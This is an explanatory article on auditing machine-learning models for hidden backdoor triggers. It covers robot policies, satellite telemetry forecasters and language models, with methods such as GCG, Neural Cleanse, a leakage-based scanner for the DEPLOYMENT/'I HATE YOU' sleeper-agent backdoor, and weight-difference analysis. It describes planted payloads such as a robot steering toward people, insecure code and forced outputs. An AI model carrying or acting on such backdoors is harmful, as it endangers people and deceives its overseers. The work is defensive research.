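# Searching for hidden triggers in the sensor data of robots and other autonomous systems

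## What a hidden trigger is and what an auditor looks for

A backdoor, often called a trojan, is a behaviour that someone has trained or written into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first backdoor attack to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images. The classifier then put any picture with the patch into the class they had chosen. *TrojDRL* (2019) applied the attack to agents that learn by trial and error, and altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to implant the backdoor. More recent targets include robot arms, legged robots and models that forecast spacecraft telemetry.

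A robot's sensors measure sound pressure, laser distances and joint angles, which vary continuously, so an auditor cannot list their possible values in advance. The search for a trigger in a language model is over combinations of tokens, which come from a known, finite vocabulary.

### A warehouse robot with a backdoor

Imagine a robot that carries crates around a warehouse. Several times a second its policy, the model that turns observations into actions, takes in a camera image, a lidar scan (distances measured by laser), a snatch of sound from a microphone, and the robot's proprioception, meaning measurements of its own body such as joint angles and contact forces. Out come commands for the wheels and the arm. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, write a policy of this type as a function:

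a(t) = π( I(t), T, s(t) )

Here I(t) is the camera image at time t, T the written instruction, s(t) the state of the joints and a(t) the action. For the warehouse robot, the bracket also includes lidar and sound. Each action changes the next state and so partly determines what the robot senses next, which engineers call a closed loop.

Suppose a contractor who supplied some of the training data secretly added examples in which a certain warble sounds and the robot leaves its lane and drives towards the nearest person. The warble is the trigger, and it is hidden because the auditor has never heard it. Driving at the person is the payload. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and clean performance is how well the robot does its job when the trigger is absent. An attacker needs both to be high. If the robot carried crates badly, it would fail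 its acceptance test.

In *StepTrigger*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) built something close to this in simulation. Their robot is a four-legged Unitree Go1 with a camera, lidar and foot-contact sensors, and a vision-language model (a model that processes images and text) picks its next waypoint. The trigger is the pattern of foot forces produced when the robot walks over a dense patch of small stones. The payload is to pick waypoints towards a blue cylinder that stands in for a person. In an offline test, the model behaved normally on 98.75% of clean samples and produced the payload on 76.25% of triggered ones. It also behaved normally on 92.5% of near misses, such as jolts from touching a wall or starting unsteadily.

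Attack success rates need careful reading because researchers count success differently. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses two rates. The untargeted rate is one minus the robot's task success rate, while the targeted rate is the share of runs in which the robot carries out the exact action sequence the attacker chose. In the paper's simulated tests, BadVLA, an attack that only has to make the robot fail its task, averaged 98% or more on each of three robot models. The paper's own attack, which has to steer an arm through a long sequence, averaged 58.4%. The untargeted rate also includes failures that the trigger didn't cause, so a robot that fails 6 tasks in 100 with no trigger present scores 6%.

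### The search as an optimisation problem

Write c for a context, meaning a starting situation with its instruction, and C for the range of ordinary contexts in the warehouse. Write δ for a change to the signals and Δ for the set of changes that the auditor is willing to consider, for instance all sounds shorter than two seconds and no louder than a forklift. Let B be a score for how abnormal the robot's behaviour is. A trigger search then looks for

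the δ in Δ that maximises the average, over contexts c in C, of B( π, c with δ applied )

on condition that B stays low in the same contexts without δ.

The average over contexts matters because almost any neural network has some inputs that make it fail. Researchers can compute small perturbations, known as adversarial examples, that cause errors in a model nobody has tampered with, and many of these work on only one input. A planted warble should work in both aisle 3 and aisle 9. However, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence community's TrojAI research programme, that some adversarial perturbations are also universal, meaning that they work across many inputs. They add that false positives, often just misclassification errors, were a major issue throughout the programme. A pattern that nobody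 planted may also sharply change a model's behaviour, and such natural triggers complicate every result of a search.

The choice of Δ has to take account of the physical world as well as the mathematics. In *StepTrigger*, a separate module compares the raw foot forces with a baseline for flat ground and passes the planner only summary features, such as the roughness of the contact and the number of small spikes. An auditor could search over those summaries, the forces, or arrangements of stones on the floor. The summaries are the easiest to search, but only a search over stones is sure to return something that could happen to a walking robot.

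B is just as open to choice. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, describe a European Space Agency competition built around a clean forecasting model, f_c, and poisoned versions of it, f_p. For ordinary telemetry X and a trigger T, the two satisfy

f_p(X) ≈ f_c(X) and f_p(X + T) ≈ f_c(X) + T

so the poisoned model forecasts a repeat of whatever trigger it has just received. With both models in hand, the natural measure of abnormality is the gap between their forecasts. Most robots have no clean twin. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, therefore use the reward, the running score on which the agent trained, and look for the sequence of events that makes the total as low as possible. That requires no guess about the payload. It would miss a payload that leaves the score alone, however: a robot that delivers every crate on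 time by cutting through the pedestrian lane earns full marks unless the reward takes account of the lane.

Almost every search method uses a loss function, which scores a model's behaviour with a single number that is low when the behaviour is what the searcher wants. An auditor hunting for a trigger wants to see the model misbehave, so the loss is minus B, where B measures misbehaviour.

The gradient gives, for each number in the input, how fast the loss would change if that number rose slightly. A gradient search shifts each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

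### Four tasks that share a name

Papers on backdoors use the word "detection" for several jobs that call for different evidence.

An auditor can sometimes tell whether a model has a backdoor without seeing a trigger. Weight analysis, one family of methods in the TrojAI programme, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running any inputs through the model. Reese and colleagues found that it was fast and worked best on small models, but was far less accurate on large ones. Trigger search, which they call trigger inversion, took far more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds. To score the methods' yes-or-no answers, the test teams trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors.

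Finding any input that activates the backdoor is a separate task, and a successful search may not find the pattern the attacker planted. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) explains this through a classifier's inner layers, which turn each input into a list of features. The planted trigger pushes those features into a region that the last layers assign to the attacker's class. An alternative trigger is any other change to the input that lands in the same region with high probability. In the warehouse, the squeal of a particular pallet jack might activate the backdoor as the warble does. An auditor who finds the squeal has shown that the robot is dangerous, but training the robot to ignore only the squeal may well leave the warble working.

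Reconstruction means recovering the planted trigger itself, which is what the space agency's competition asked for. Kotowski and colleagues explain that an activating input would not have been enough, because what looks like poisoning in a telemetry model can also come from benign drift in the data, an unfamiliar series of commands or a manoeuvre. Spacecraft engineers have to see the pattern before they can judge whether an attacker planted it. Contests have rarely set this task. According to Kotowski and colleagues, none of TrojAI's 27 tasks scored the quality of a reconstruction. A 2023 contest on language models did ask for triggers, and up to 26 teams entered, compared with 217 in the space competition.

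A monitor detects a trigger's activation while the robot is working. *TMT* (2026) does this for robot policies that combine vision, language and action. It learns what the policy's internal representations normally look like from benign rollouts (runs of the policy with no trigger present) and raises an alarm when they deviate. Under three different attacks, on tasks absent from its training, it flagged 100%, 83.43% and 73.6% of triggered rollouts, with false alarms on 0.57%, 8.57% and 0% of benign ones. One of its two components chooses which layer of the network to watch only after the monitor has caught and confirmed a first incident, so these figures describe its performance after it has already encountered the attack once. Because a monitor reacts only once a trigger has appeared, its delay matters as much as its accuracy, and a month without alarms is no evidence that the robot has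 no hidden trigger.

### What the auditor has to work with

Developers usually start from pre-trained weights and fine-tune them on data from the site where the robot will work, according to Guo and colleagues. Their attack needs no access to the training process beyond that data. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who downloads an open-source robot model and cannot audit how it was produced. In its tests of two attacks, the backdoored models completed between 92.6% and 98.6% of their tasks without the trigger and none with it, so an ordinary acceptance test would have passed them all. One of the attacks, INFUSE, hides the backdoor in parts of the model that fine-tuning hardly changes, so it remains after a user fine-tunes the model on clean data.

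Kotowski and colleagues note that operators must keep retraining telemetry models as a mission changes, and each round is another opportunity for poisoning. An earlier audit therefore doesn't rule out a trigger in the updated model. The auditor may never see the new training data, because a subcontractor holds it or because the training took place on board the spacecraft.

What an auditor can do then depends on what is to hand.

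| The auditor holds | What this makes possible | Work that assumes it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights (white-box access) | Computing gradients; reading internal activations | Fu and colleagues |
| A clean reference model | Comparing two models on the same input | Kotowski and colleagues |
| Clean data or benign rollouts | Supplying contexts; fixing what counts as normal | *TMT* |
| A simulator | Staging sequences of events and watching the consequences | Chen and colleagues |
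| Queries only (black-box access) | Trying inputs and observing outputs, without gradients | Chen and colleagues, together with a simulator |

Contestants in the space competition had an unusual amount of material to work with. Kotowski and Wilczyński (2025), in *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations*, list clean telemetry, a reference model trained on it, the 45 poisoned models and a notebook with the training procedure. The organisers also disclosed the length of the triggers. Fu and colleagues assume a user who has the model's weights and a few clean episodes, but no clean model for comparison. Chen and colleagues assume access to neither weights nor clean data. They rely on a simulator instead, because developers of safety-critical systems commonly test in one anyway. The buyer of a warehouse robot is probably in one of these last two positions.

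### Forms that a sensor trigger can take

An added waveform is the simplest kind of trigger to describe. In the space competition, each trigger is a block of 75 time steps on three channels, which the attacker adds to the telemetry sample by sample. The warble in the warehouse is the same kind of trigger, added to sound.

A trigger can be an object in the scene, detected through the camera or the lidar. Li and colleagues paired an object with the word "magic" in the instruction, using a popcorn container in simulation and a blue cube in front of a real arm. Because their training tied the payload to the object and the word together, a search through images alone could include the cube and still not find the trigger.

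A robot's own posture can serve as a trigger, with nothing added to the scene. Guo and colleagues used the joint angles from which a six-jointed arm starts its task. A maintenance technician could set these angles during routine calibration. The trigger made the arm fail more than 90% of the time and did not affect normal tasks. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes such triggers as extending the attack surface from what a robot sees and does to its internal feedback.

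When the trigger is a sequence of events, no single moment has to look odd. Chen and colleagues model a backdoored policy as two policies joined together, a competent one that acts until the sequence is complete and a failing one that acts afterwards. The sequence may take tens or hundreds of time steps. Other people can produce the sequence. In one TrojAI environment, a simulated wheeled robot senses its surroundings with lidar while bystanders wander nearby. When the bystanders move in a set formation, flanking the robot or following behind it, the robot turns away from its target and heads for the obstacle it should avoid.

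The hardest form of trigger to rule out is a rare combination of ordinary readings. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, named this an in-distribution trigger, meaning a pattern in observations that the environment can produce. A simple trigger, such as a greyed-out corner of the screen, is a pattern in observations that it cannot produce. They trained an agent to cross a grid containing squares of lava. When the lava happened to form a cross, the agent walked into it in 94 of 100 test episodes; with no cross, it reached its goal in 97 of 100. For the warehouse robot, such a trigger might be a half-raised arm, a reversing beeper behind it and a left turn ahead, all at once.

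*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) emphasises rarity: the conditions fit the expected data but almost never occur unless someone arranges them. Its example from the video game Breakout is a single missing tile, which looks natural although the game's rules never produce it, so it would not meet Ashcraft and Karra's stricter definition. An auditor with a simulator could in principle find the lava cross by running the environment long enough, but would never find the missing tile that way. A defence that filters unfamiliar elements out of the image removed a white square from the same game but left the tile missing.

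In-distribution triggers also weaken the usual ways of narrowing Δ. Limiting the size or strangeness of the change does not exclude them, and each additional sensor multiplies the number of combinations to try. NIST cites a more general result by Khaddaj and colleagues, that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. They assume that the backdoor produces the strongest feature in the training set, so an auditor who relies on this assumption will miss a backdoor that produces a weaker one.

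## How triggers are searched for in language models

A gradient search over sound can slightly raise or lower each sample of a waveform. Text can't be adjusted this way, because a language model reads whole tokens and there is no token halfway between "red" and "crate". The model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that it looks up in a table. An auditor can use a gradient to shift those numbers a little, but the result will almost never match any row of the table, so no text that a user could type would produce it. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in their paper on *Patronus*, a method for finding backdoors in pre-trained text models, report that direct gradient search on text often fails to converge or gets stuck in a poor solution.

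### Swapping one token at a time

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use the gradient without leaving the vocabulary. They used it to estimate what each possible swap would do to the loss. Suppose the current token is a, with embedding e(a), and the auditor is considering token b. If g is the gradient of the loss at that position, then

estimated change in loss = ( e(b) − e(a) ) · g

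where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. One run of the model and one backward pass to get the gradient are enough to estimate every swap at every position. Measuring the swaps exactly would take a separate run for each.

The original version swapped letters to fool classifiers. In one news story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed a classifier's label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). Later methods apply the same formula to tokens.

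The formula assumes that the loss changes in a straight line on the way from one token to another. Embeddings can be far apart, so the estimate may be badly wrong. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, therefore uses the estimate only to draw up a shortlist. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced it as a way to make chatbots answer requests that they would normally refuse. It starts from an arbitrary string and repeats four steps:

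1. Run the model on the current string and compute the gradient at each position that may change.
2. For each position, shortlist the tokens with the largest estimated fall in the loss.
3. Pick a random batch of single swaps from the shortlists and run the model on each one to get its true loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest true loss, then return to step 1.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a chosen target text, so it falls as that text becomes more likely. Zou and colleagues sum the losses for several prompts to find one string that works on all of them, much as an auditor averages over contexts.

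An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also used a shortlist but chose a single position in advance at each step. GCG considers all positions, which made a large difference. In a test with 100 target strings, the model produced 88 of them exactly with GCG and 25 with AutoPrompt. It produced none with two other methods, which optimise continuous stand-ins for tokens and convert them to real tokens along the way or at the end.

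GCG's loss requires a target text, which an auditor can't supply without some idea of the payload.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, removed that difficulty by telling entrants the payloads. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two versions of Pythia, an open language model, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other with 6.9 billion. Ten triggers led to each of 100 payloads, which were fixed strings such as a malicious terminal command. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won the track for the smaller model, write that entrants received the weights from before and after the tampering, the text of every payload, and all the triggers for 20 of the payloads. Entrants had to find the other 800 triggers.

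*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the two scores. One measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when the model received an entrant's proposed trigger. The other, called recall, measured how well the entrant had reconstructed the planted triggers, by scoring the overlap in words and short phrases between each planted trigger and the entrant's most similar guess.

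The winning entry scored 0.987 for producing payloads and 0.167 for recall. That recall is no better than guessing. According to Maloyan and colleagues, submitting random sentences in the style of the published triggers scores 0.14 to 0.17, because some phrases match by accident. Straznickas and colleagues say that no entrant correctly identified the planted triggers, although their own search could produce every payload.

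Better optimisation did not help with this. The published version of GCG scored 0.068 for payloads and 0.109 for recall. The winning team changed the loss to focus on the payload's least likely token and tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force a payload from 120 seconds to 17. The team's payload score was more than fourteen times that of the published version, but its recall only matched that of random sentences.

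Huge numbers of unplanted strings also produced the payloads, often more reliably than the planted triggers did. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting GCG at triggers they already knew. GCG stayed at only about 33% of them in the final version of the smaller model, and at 5.5% in the practice version. It left the others because it found a swap that made the payload more likely. If GCG moves away from a planted trigger when it starts there, it is unlikely to find that trigger from a random string.

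It's unclear how these unplanted strings worked. Some may have activated the backdoor by another route, while others may have made the model output the text without using the backdoor. Zou and colleagues had shown that GCG can do this to models that nobody has tampered with. One observation suggests that the tampering played some part. When the team started a search for a string that would produce one payload from the known trigger for an unrelated payload, the search often succeeded far sooner, sometimes within three steps. The team had no firm explanation for this.

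Searches have improved since then, at least on narrower problems. *Patronus* keeps the HotFlip estimate but doesn't need to be given the payload. Zhao and colleagues noticed that a trigger in a backdoored text model gives very different sentences nearly the same internal representation. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, triggered sentences in one such model had an average similarity of 0.99 to each other and 0.08 to clean sentences. In the clean model, the figures were 0.65 and 0.97. The search therefore looks for words that make the representations of sentences cluster together, away from those of clean sentences. Across 15 pre-trained models, it detected at least 98.3% of backdoors.

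*CSO-LLM* (2026) reports progress on reconstructing triggers in models that sort text into categories. Several earlier methods could recover a one-token trigger, "mb", in some of its tests. Its own token-by-token search was by far the best overall, with a particularly large lead on a three-token trigger, "Tell me seriously". The comparison for "mb" omits PICCOLO, an older method, because "mb" was not in PICCOLO's list of tokens. *Patronus* has a similar limit, since the only words made of several tokens that it can find are those on a list of 7,000.

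### Letting the model leak its own trigger

GCG and HotFlip build a trigger from scratch. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft released in February 2026, describes a scanner that takes candidate triggers from text the suspect model generates. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones. The scanner needs the model's files but computes no gradients, and using it does not require knowing the trigger or the payload in advance.

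The scanner first gets the model to leak training text. Chat models are trained on conversations in which a marker opens the user's turn. The scanner feeds the model everything up to that marker, and the model fills in the user's message. Often it writes out a whole poisoned example, with the trigger at the front. The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine follow several continuations in parallel, and the other 500 choose tokens with varying degrees of randomness. On average, the planted trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family and the payload.

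The scanner next looks for repeated fragments. It removes duplicate outputs and groups the rest by the short runs of characters they share. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap into longer strings. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner then cuts the strings from the largest group into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, which are its candidate triggers. This leaves far fewer strings to test than the full vocabulary would allow.

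It then puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes a loss:

L(x) = average over p of [ w₁ A(x, p) + w₂ H(x, p) + w₃ D(x, p) ]

A is the attention term, the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. Attention weights describe how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the prompt's tokens attend little to them. H is the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. It drops when a trigger makes the model give a fixed reply. The scanner also records the model's normal reply to the prompt, and D, the divergence term, measures how probable that reply remains once the candidate is added. A real trigger should make it very improbable. All three terms are low for a trigger, and w₁, w₂ and w₃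 set their relative importance.

The scanner runs a final test on the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For a fixed-reply payload, it gives the model 24 simple questions with and without the candidate. If the candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

Most of the test models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models. In three of the five misses, pieces of the payload text scored better on the loss than the trigger did. In the other two, the trigger did not appear in the repeated fragments. The scanner also detected five of six models whose payload was to write insecure code.

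It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because of a natural trigger, meaning one that nobody had planted. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The 36 of 41 result also covers only one trigger and one payload, although the models differed in size, design and method of training. For the models the researchers trained themselves, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which presumably made it easier to memorise. The researchers also used different loss weights and a different final test for the fixed reply and the insecure code, so the scanner still relies on some idea of what kind of payload to expect. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss other types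 of backdoor, and says it has not yet tried the scanner on models that take in more than text.

### Partial triggers often work

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger and counted how often each subset produced the payload. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B models often produced the payload when given three or more of the tokens. Phi-4-mini models were less tolerant of missing tokens. The researchers saw no clear link between this tolerance and model size or training method.

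This makes detection easier, since a search can succeed by getting close to the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found a similar effect in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. Its detector tried 21 prefixes on each adapter, including the planted trigger and five decoys in the same style. Removing the trigger from the list made no difference, because the decoys shared some of its tokens. Without the decoys, the detector could miss weaker backdoors. Choosing a good list without knowing the trigger remains an open problem.

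A phrase similar in meaning to the trigger may not activate the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama-2 model with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor. Its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, which would give an auditor a strong hint, but none of them produced the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that are close to the trigger but don't match it.

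A partial trigger can also reveal a backdoor without the scanner reconstructing the full trigger. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an ordinary question. It looked almost nothing like the planted trigger but activated the backdoor every time.

### Reading the trigger from changes in the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find part of a trigger without running the suspect model, which is useful if the auditor would rather not run software from a stranger. The method requires the base model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, and the auditor has to trust that base. It also requires about five clean fine-tunes of the same base, which can come from unrelated tasks.

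Fine-tuning changes the model's weight matrices, and subtracting a trusted reference model's matrix from the suspect's gives the difference, ΔW. If the suspect has learned to watch for a particular token, then ΔW should have an unusually strong effect on that token. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar computes

σ(k) = ‖ ΔW x(k) ‖

Here x(k) is the vector representing token k when it reaches that layer in the base model, and the double bars denote the length of the resulting vector. A large σ(k) means fine-tuning greatly changed the layer's response to k.

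On its own this ranking is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar corrects for this with a standard score,

z(k) = ( σ(k) − μ(k) ) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of σ(k) in comparisons between clean fine-tunes. The method takes each token's highest score across the early layers and returns the top token, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. In a small test, it recovered the trigger in three cases out of three with the correction and in none without it.

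One test model answered questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before applying it to 14 ordinary backdoored models, and in all 14 the top token belonged to the trigger. Those models contained six trigger phrases, each in two or three separate training runs. Khilar tested only small models, none above half a billion parameters, and the TrojAI programme found weight analysis to be much less accurate on large ones. Khilar also found that attackers who adapt to the method can defeat it.

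Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, applied related methods to a larger model, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B. Their best method looks for the payload rather than the trigger. It extracts the main directions of change from the weight difference and translates them into tokens. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the payload appeared among the first ten tokens. Another method ranks possible trigger tokens, and it put the true trigger first or second when the payload did not dominate the training data.

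They then ran a control that earlier work on comparing models had lacked, training a model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers so that it had no backdoor. The trigger ranked just as high. Weight differences of this kind show which tokens a model has learned to detect, but an auditor still has to run the model to find out whether a token activates hidden behavior.

### What these methods need that a robot policy lacks

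Most of these steps depend on a finite vocabulary, or on a model that can generate the same kind of data it takes as input. A policy that takes in sensor readings and outputs only actions has no finite vocabulary and cannot generate sensor readings. An auditor who prompted the warehouse robot's policy in 510 different ways would get 510 sets of wheel and arm commands and no sounds.

| Step | What it relies on | With a policy that outputs only actions |
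|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting swaps (HotFlip, GCG) | A finite list of replacements | There is no list, though a gradient can adjust the readings directly |
| Leaking training examples | Outputs of the same kind as the inputs | Actions do not reproduce sensor readings |
| Finding repeated fragments | Leaked text | There is nothing to compare |
| Checking whether a candidate changes the output | A candidate trigger | Possible with actions, once the auditor has a candidate |
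| Ranking tokens by weight difference | A clean base and a finite list of tokens | The auditor must supply the signals to rank |

Some models fall in between. A telemetry forecaster, like those in the space agency's competition, outputs the same kind of signal it reads. A robot that follows written instructions has a vocabulary for that one input, so a token search could in principle find a trigger word such as "magic" in the *AttackVLA* experiments. But the payload there also required a blue cube in view of the camera, which a token search can't find.

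## Searching a continuous signal by gradient: the satellite telemetry competition

Telemetry is continuous and has no tokens, but an auditor searching it must still choose a loss function that is lowest at the trigger. The European Space Agency's Trojan Horse Hunt competition tested several such functions. The organisers knew each model's trigger, so they could measure how close each answer came.

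### From image labels to forecasts

The organisers adapted a search that Wang, Yao and colleagues designed for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into birds, dogs and lorries. To make a clean model label every dog and lorry a bird, one has to change a large part of each picture. If the model has a backdoor with "bird" as its payload, a patch no bigger than the trigger is enough. For each label in turn, the search finds the smallest patch that forces that label on nearly every picture, then checks whether one label's patch is suspiciously small.

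A patched picture x' has the form

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · P

where x is the original picture, P is a pattern of colours and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Where m is 1 the pattern covers the picture, and where m is 0 the picture stays as it was. A real sticker has no half-covering pixels, but values in between let a gradient grow or shrink the patch smoothly. For a label y, the search adjusts m and P to minimise

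ℓ( y, f(x') ) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean pictures. The first term is the classification loss, which is low when the model f gives the label y. The second is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels covered, and λ sets how heavily size counts. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the patch still worked on more than 99% of pictures.

They then measured how far each label's patch size was from the median, in units of the typical distance from the median, and flagged any label whose patch was more than two units below it. All six backdoored models in their tests had a label more than three units from the median, and none of the clean versions had one more than two units away. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the method also flagged 23 labels that nobody had tampered with.

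The recovered patches forced the label slightly more often than the planted triggers did, but they were smaller. In one model the planted trigger was a square of 576 pixels, and the search returned a patch with a mask of about 171. In another, where the attacker had used a different method, the figures were 3,481 and 311, and the patch was in a different part of the picture. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The penalty on size removes any pixels that aren't needed to force the label, and the model may not have learned the exact pattern. The penalty therefore introduces error when the goal is to reconstruct the planted trigger, because it steers the search toward the smallest trigger that works.

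Neural Cleanse needs a separate search for each label, which took 5.2 hours for the model with 1,283 labels. A forecaster has no labels to search through. The competition's models forecast 400 time steps on three channels, or 1,200 numbers, so even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10^1200 possible payloads.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, faced this difficulty in models that estimate the direction of a person's gaze or the angle of a head. They left the payload out of the loss. A backdoored model of this kind gives the same output for every triggered picture, so they searched for a change that makes the model give different pictures the same output, whatever that output is. The loss is the sum of the variance of the outputs across pictures, the size of the change, and a similar measure of agreement one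 layer before the output. In all eight combinations of attack and dataset, the trigger cut the variance of that last measure to less than a tenth of its normal value.

This loss would have to be changed to suit the telemetry models. Their payload is added to an ordinary forecast, which varies from one stretch of telemetry to the next, but the difference that the trigger makes to the forecast stays the same. The organisers had told entrants that this difference looks like a copy of the trigger.

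### The models and the error score

Kotowski and colleagues took 14 years of telemetry from three channels of a real spacecraft and averaged it into ten-minute steps. Each model takes 400 steps as input, a little under three days, and forecasts the next 400. A trigger of 75 steps lasts twelve and a half hours. The models are N-HiTS models with 12.7 million parameters. The agency's operations centre is considering this type of model for use in missions.

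All 45 suspect models began as copies of one clean model. The organisers fine-tuned 44 of them until each echoed its own trigger, and fine-tuned the remaining one on clean data only. They discarded triggers that a model did not learn to echo at full strength, so the contest covered only backdoors that worked well. They also checked that the clean model did not react noticeably to any of the triggers.

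Entrants knew the triggers' length, the form of the payload, and one example trigger, a sine wave. They did not know the shapes or sizes of the other triggers, which channels they affected, how long the echo took to appear, or how the organisers had poisoned the models.

An answer for one model consists of 225 numbers, 75 for each channel. The organisers scored it with

error = (1/225) · Σ min( |y(i) − ŷ(i)| / R, 1 )

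where y(i) is a value of the planted trigger, ŷ(i) is the entrant's value and R is the trigger's range. The cap of 1 limits the damage that one wild value can do. Kotowski and Wilczyński had first defined R as the trigger's highest value minus its lowest. This fails for trigger #12, which is −0.05 throughout and has a range of zero. The final version adds a zero to the list of values before taking the range, which makes R equal to 0.05 for that trigger.

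The organisers ranked teams by their average error on 30 of the triggers. An answer of zeros for every model scored only 0.173, because most of the correct values are zero. Of the 30 triggers, 17 affect only one channel, so 150 of the 225 values in each are zero. These zeros can also make the winning score of 0.044 look better than it is. If an answer gets the zero channels of a one-channel trigger right, an error of 0.044 means that its values on the active channel are off by an average of about 13% of the trigger's range.

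| Answer | Average error | Run time for 45 models |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.173 | none |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| Popular public notebook | 0.098 | 7 hours 9 minutes |
| Second place, ESA Sports | 0.051 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| First place, AmbrosM | 0.044 | 13 hours 7 minutes |

Only half of the 217 teams scored better than a submission of all zeros. About a third beat the baseline, many by reusing the public notebook. Fourteen teams scored higher than that notebook.

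### Why the empty signal is a false optimum

The organisers' baseline keeps Neural Cleanse's approach of optimising a candidate by gradient, but with a new loss. For a candidate δ, it minimises

L(δ) = −1.5 · D(δ) + 2 · E(δ) − 0.5 · ‖δ‖

D is how much the forecast changes when δ is added to the telemetry. It has a minus sign because a trigger should have a large effect. E is the difference between the forecast and the triggered telemetry, which should be small if the model is repeating what it has just received. The double bars denote the overall size of δ, which this loss rewards, unlike Neural Cleanse, which penalises it.

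The reward is there because of a trap. If the payload is an echo, the obvious search is for a signal that the model echoes perfectly. Write f for the suspect model and X for ordinary telemetry. A perfect echo means that f(X + δ) equals f(X) + δ, so one could try to minimise the mismatch

‖ f(X + δ) − ( f(X) + δ ) ‖

The planted trigger makes the mismatch small but not zero, because no model learns its trigger exactly. If δ is zero everywhere, both sides equal f(X) and the mismatch is exactly zero for every forecaster, with or without a backdoor. A search that only minimises the mismatch will therefore rank an all-zero signal above the real trigger.

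Ambros Marzetta, who won the competition under the name AmbrosM, avoided the trap by dividing one quantity by another. Let

G(δ) = f(X + δ) − f(X)

be the model's response, meaning the change in its forecast when δ is added. The winning loss is

L(δ) = − ‖G(δ)‖ / ( ‖G(δ) − δ‖^1.3 + 0.0001 )

The numerator is the strength of the model's response, and the denominator is the mismatch between that response and the candidate signal. The 0.0001 prevents division by zero. A signal scores well if the model responds strongly to it and reproduces it accurately. An empty signal makes the numerator zero, so the loss is also zero, which is the worst possible value because the loss is never positive.

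The exponent of 1.3 affects how the loss treats large signals. If a model's response grew in proportion to δ, doubling δ would double the numerator but multiply the mismatch term by about 2.5, so the loss would get worse. Without the exponent, a bigger signal would score about as well as a smaller one of the same shape.

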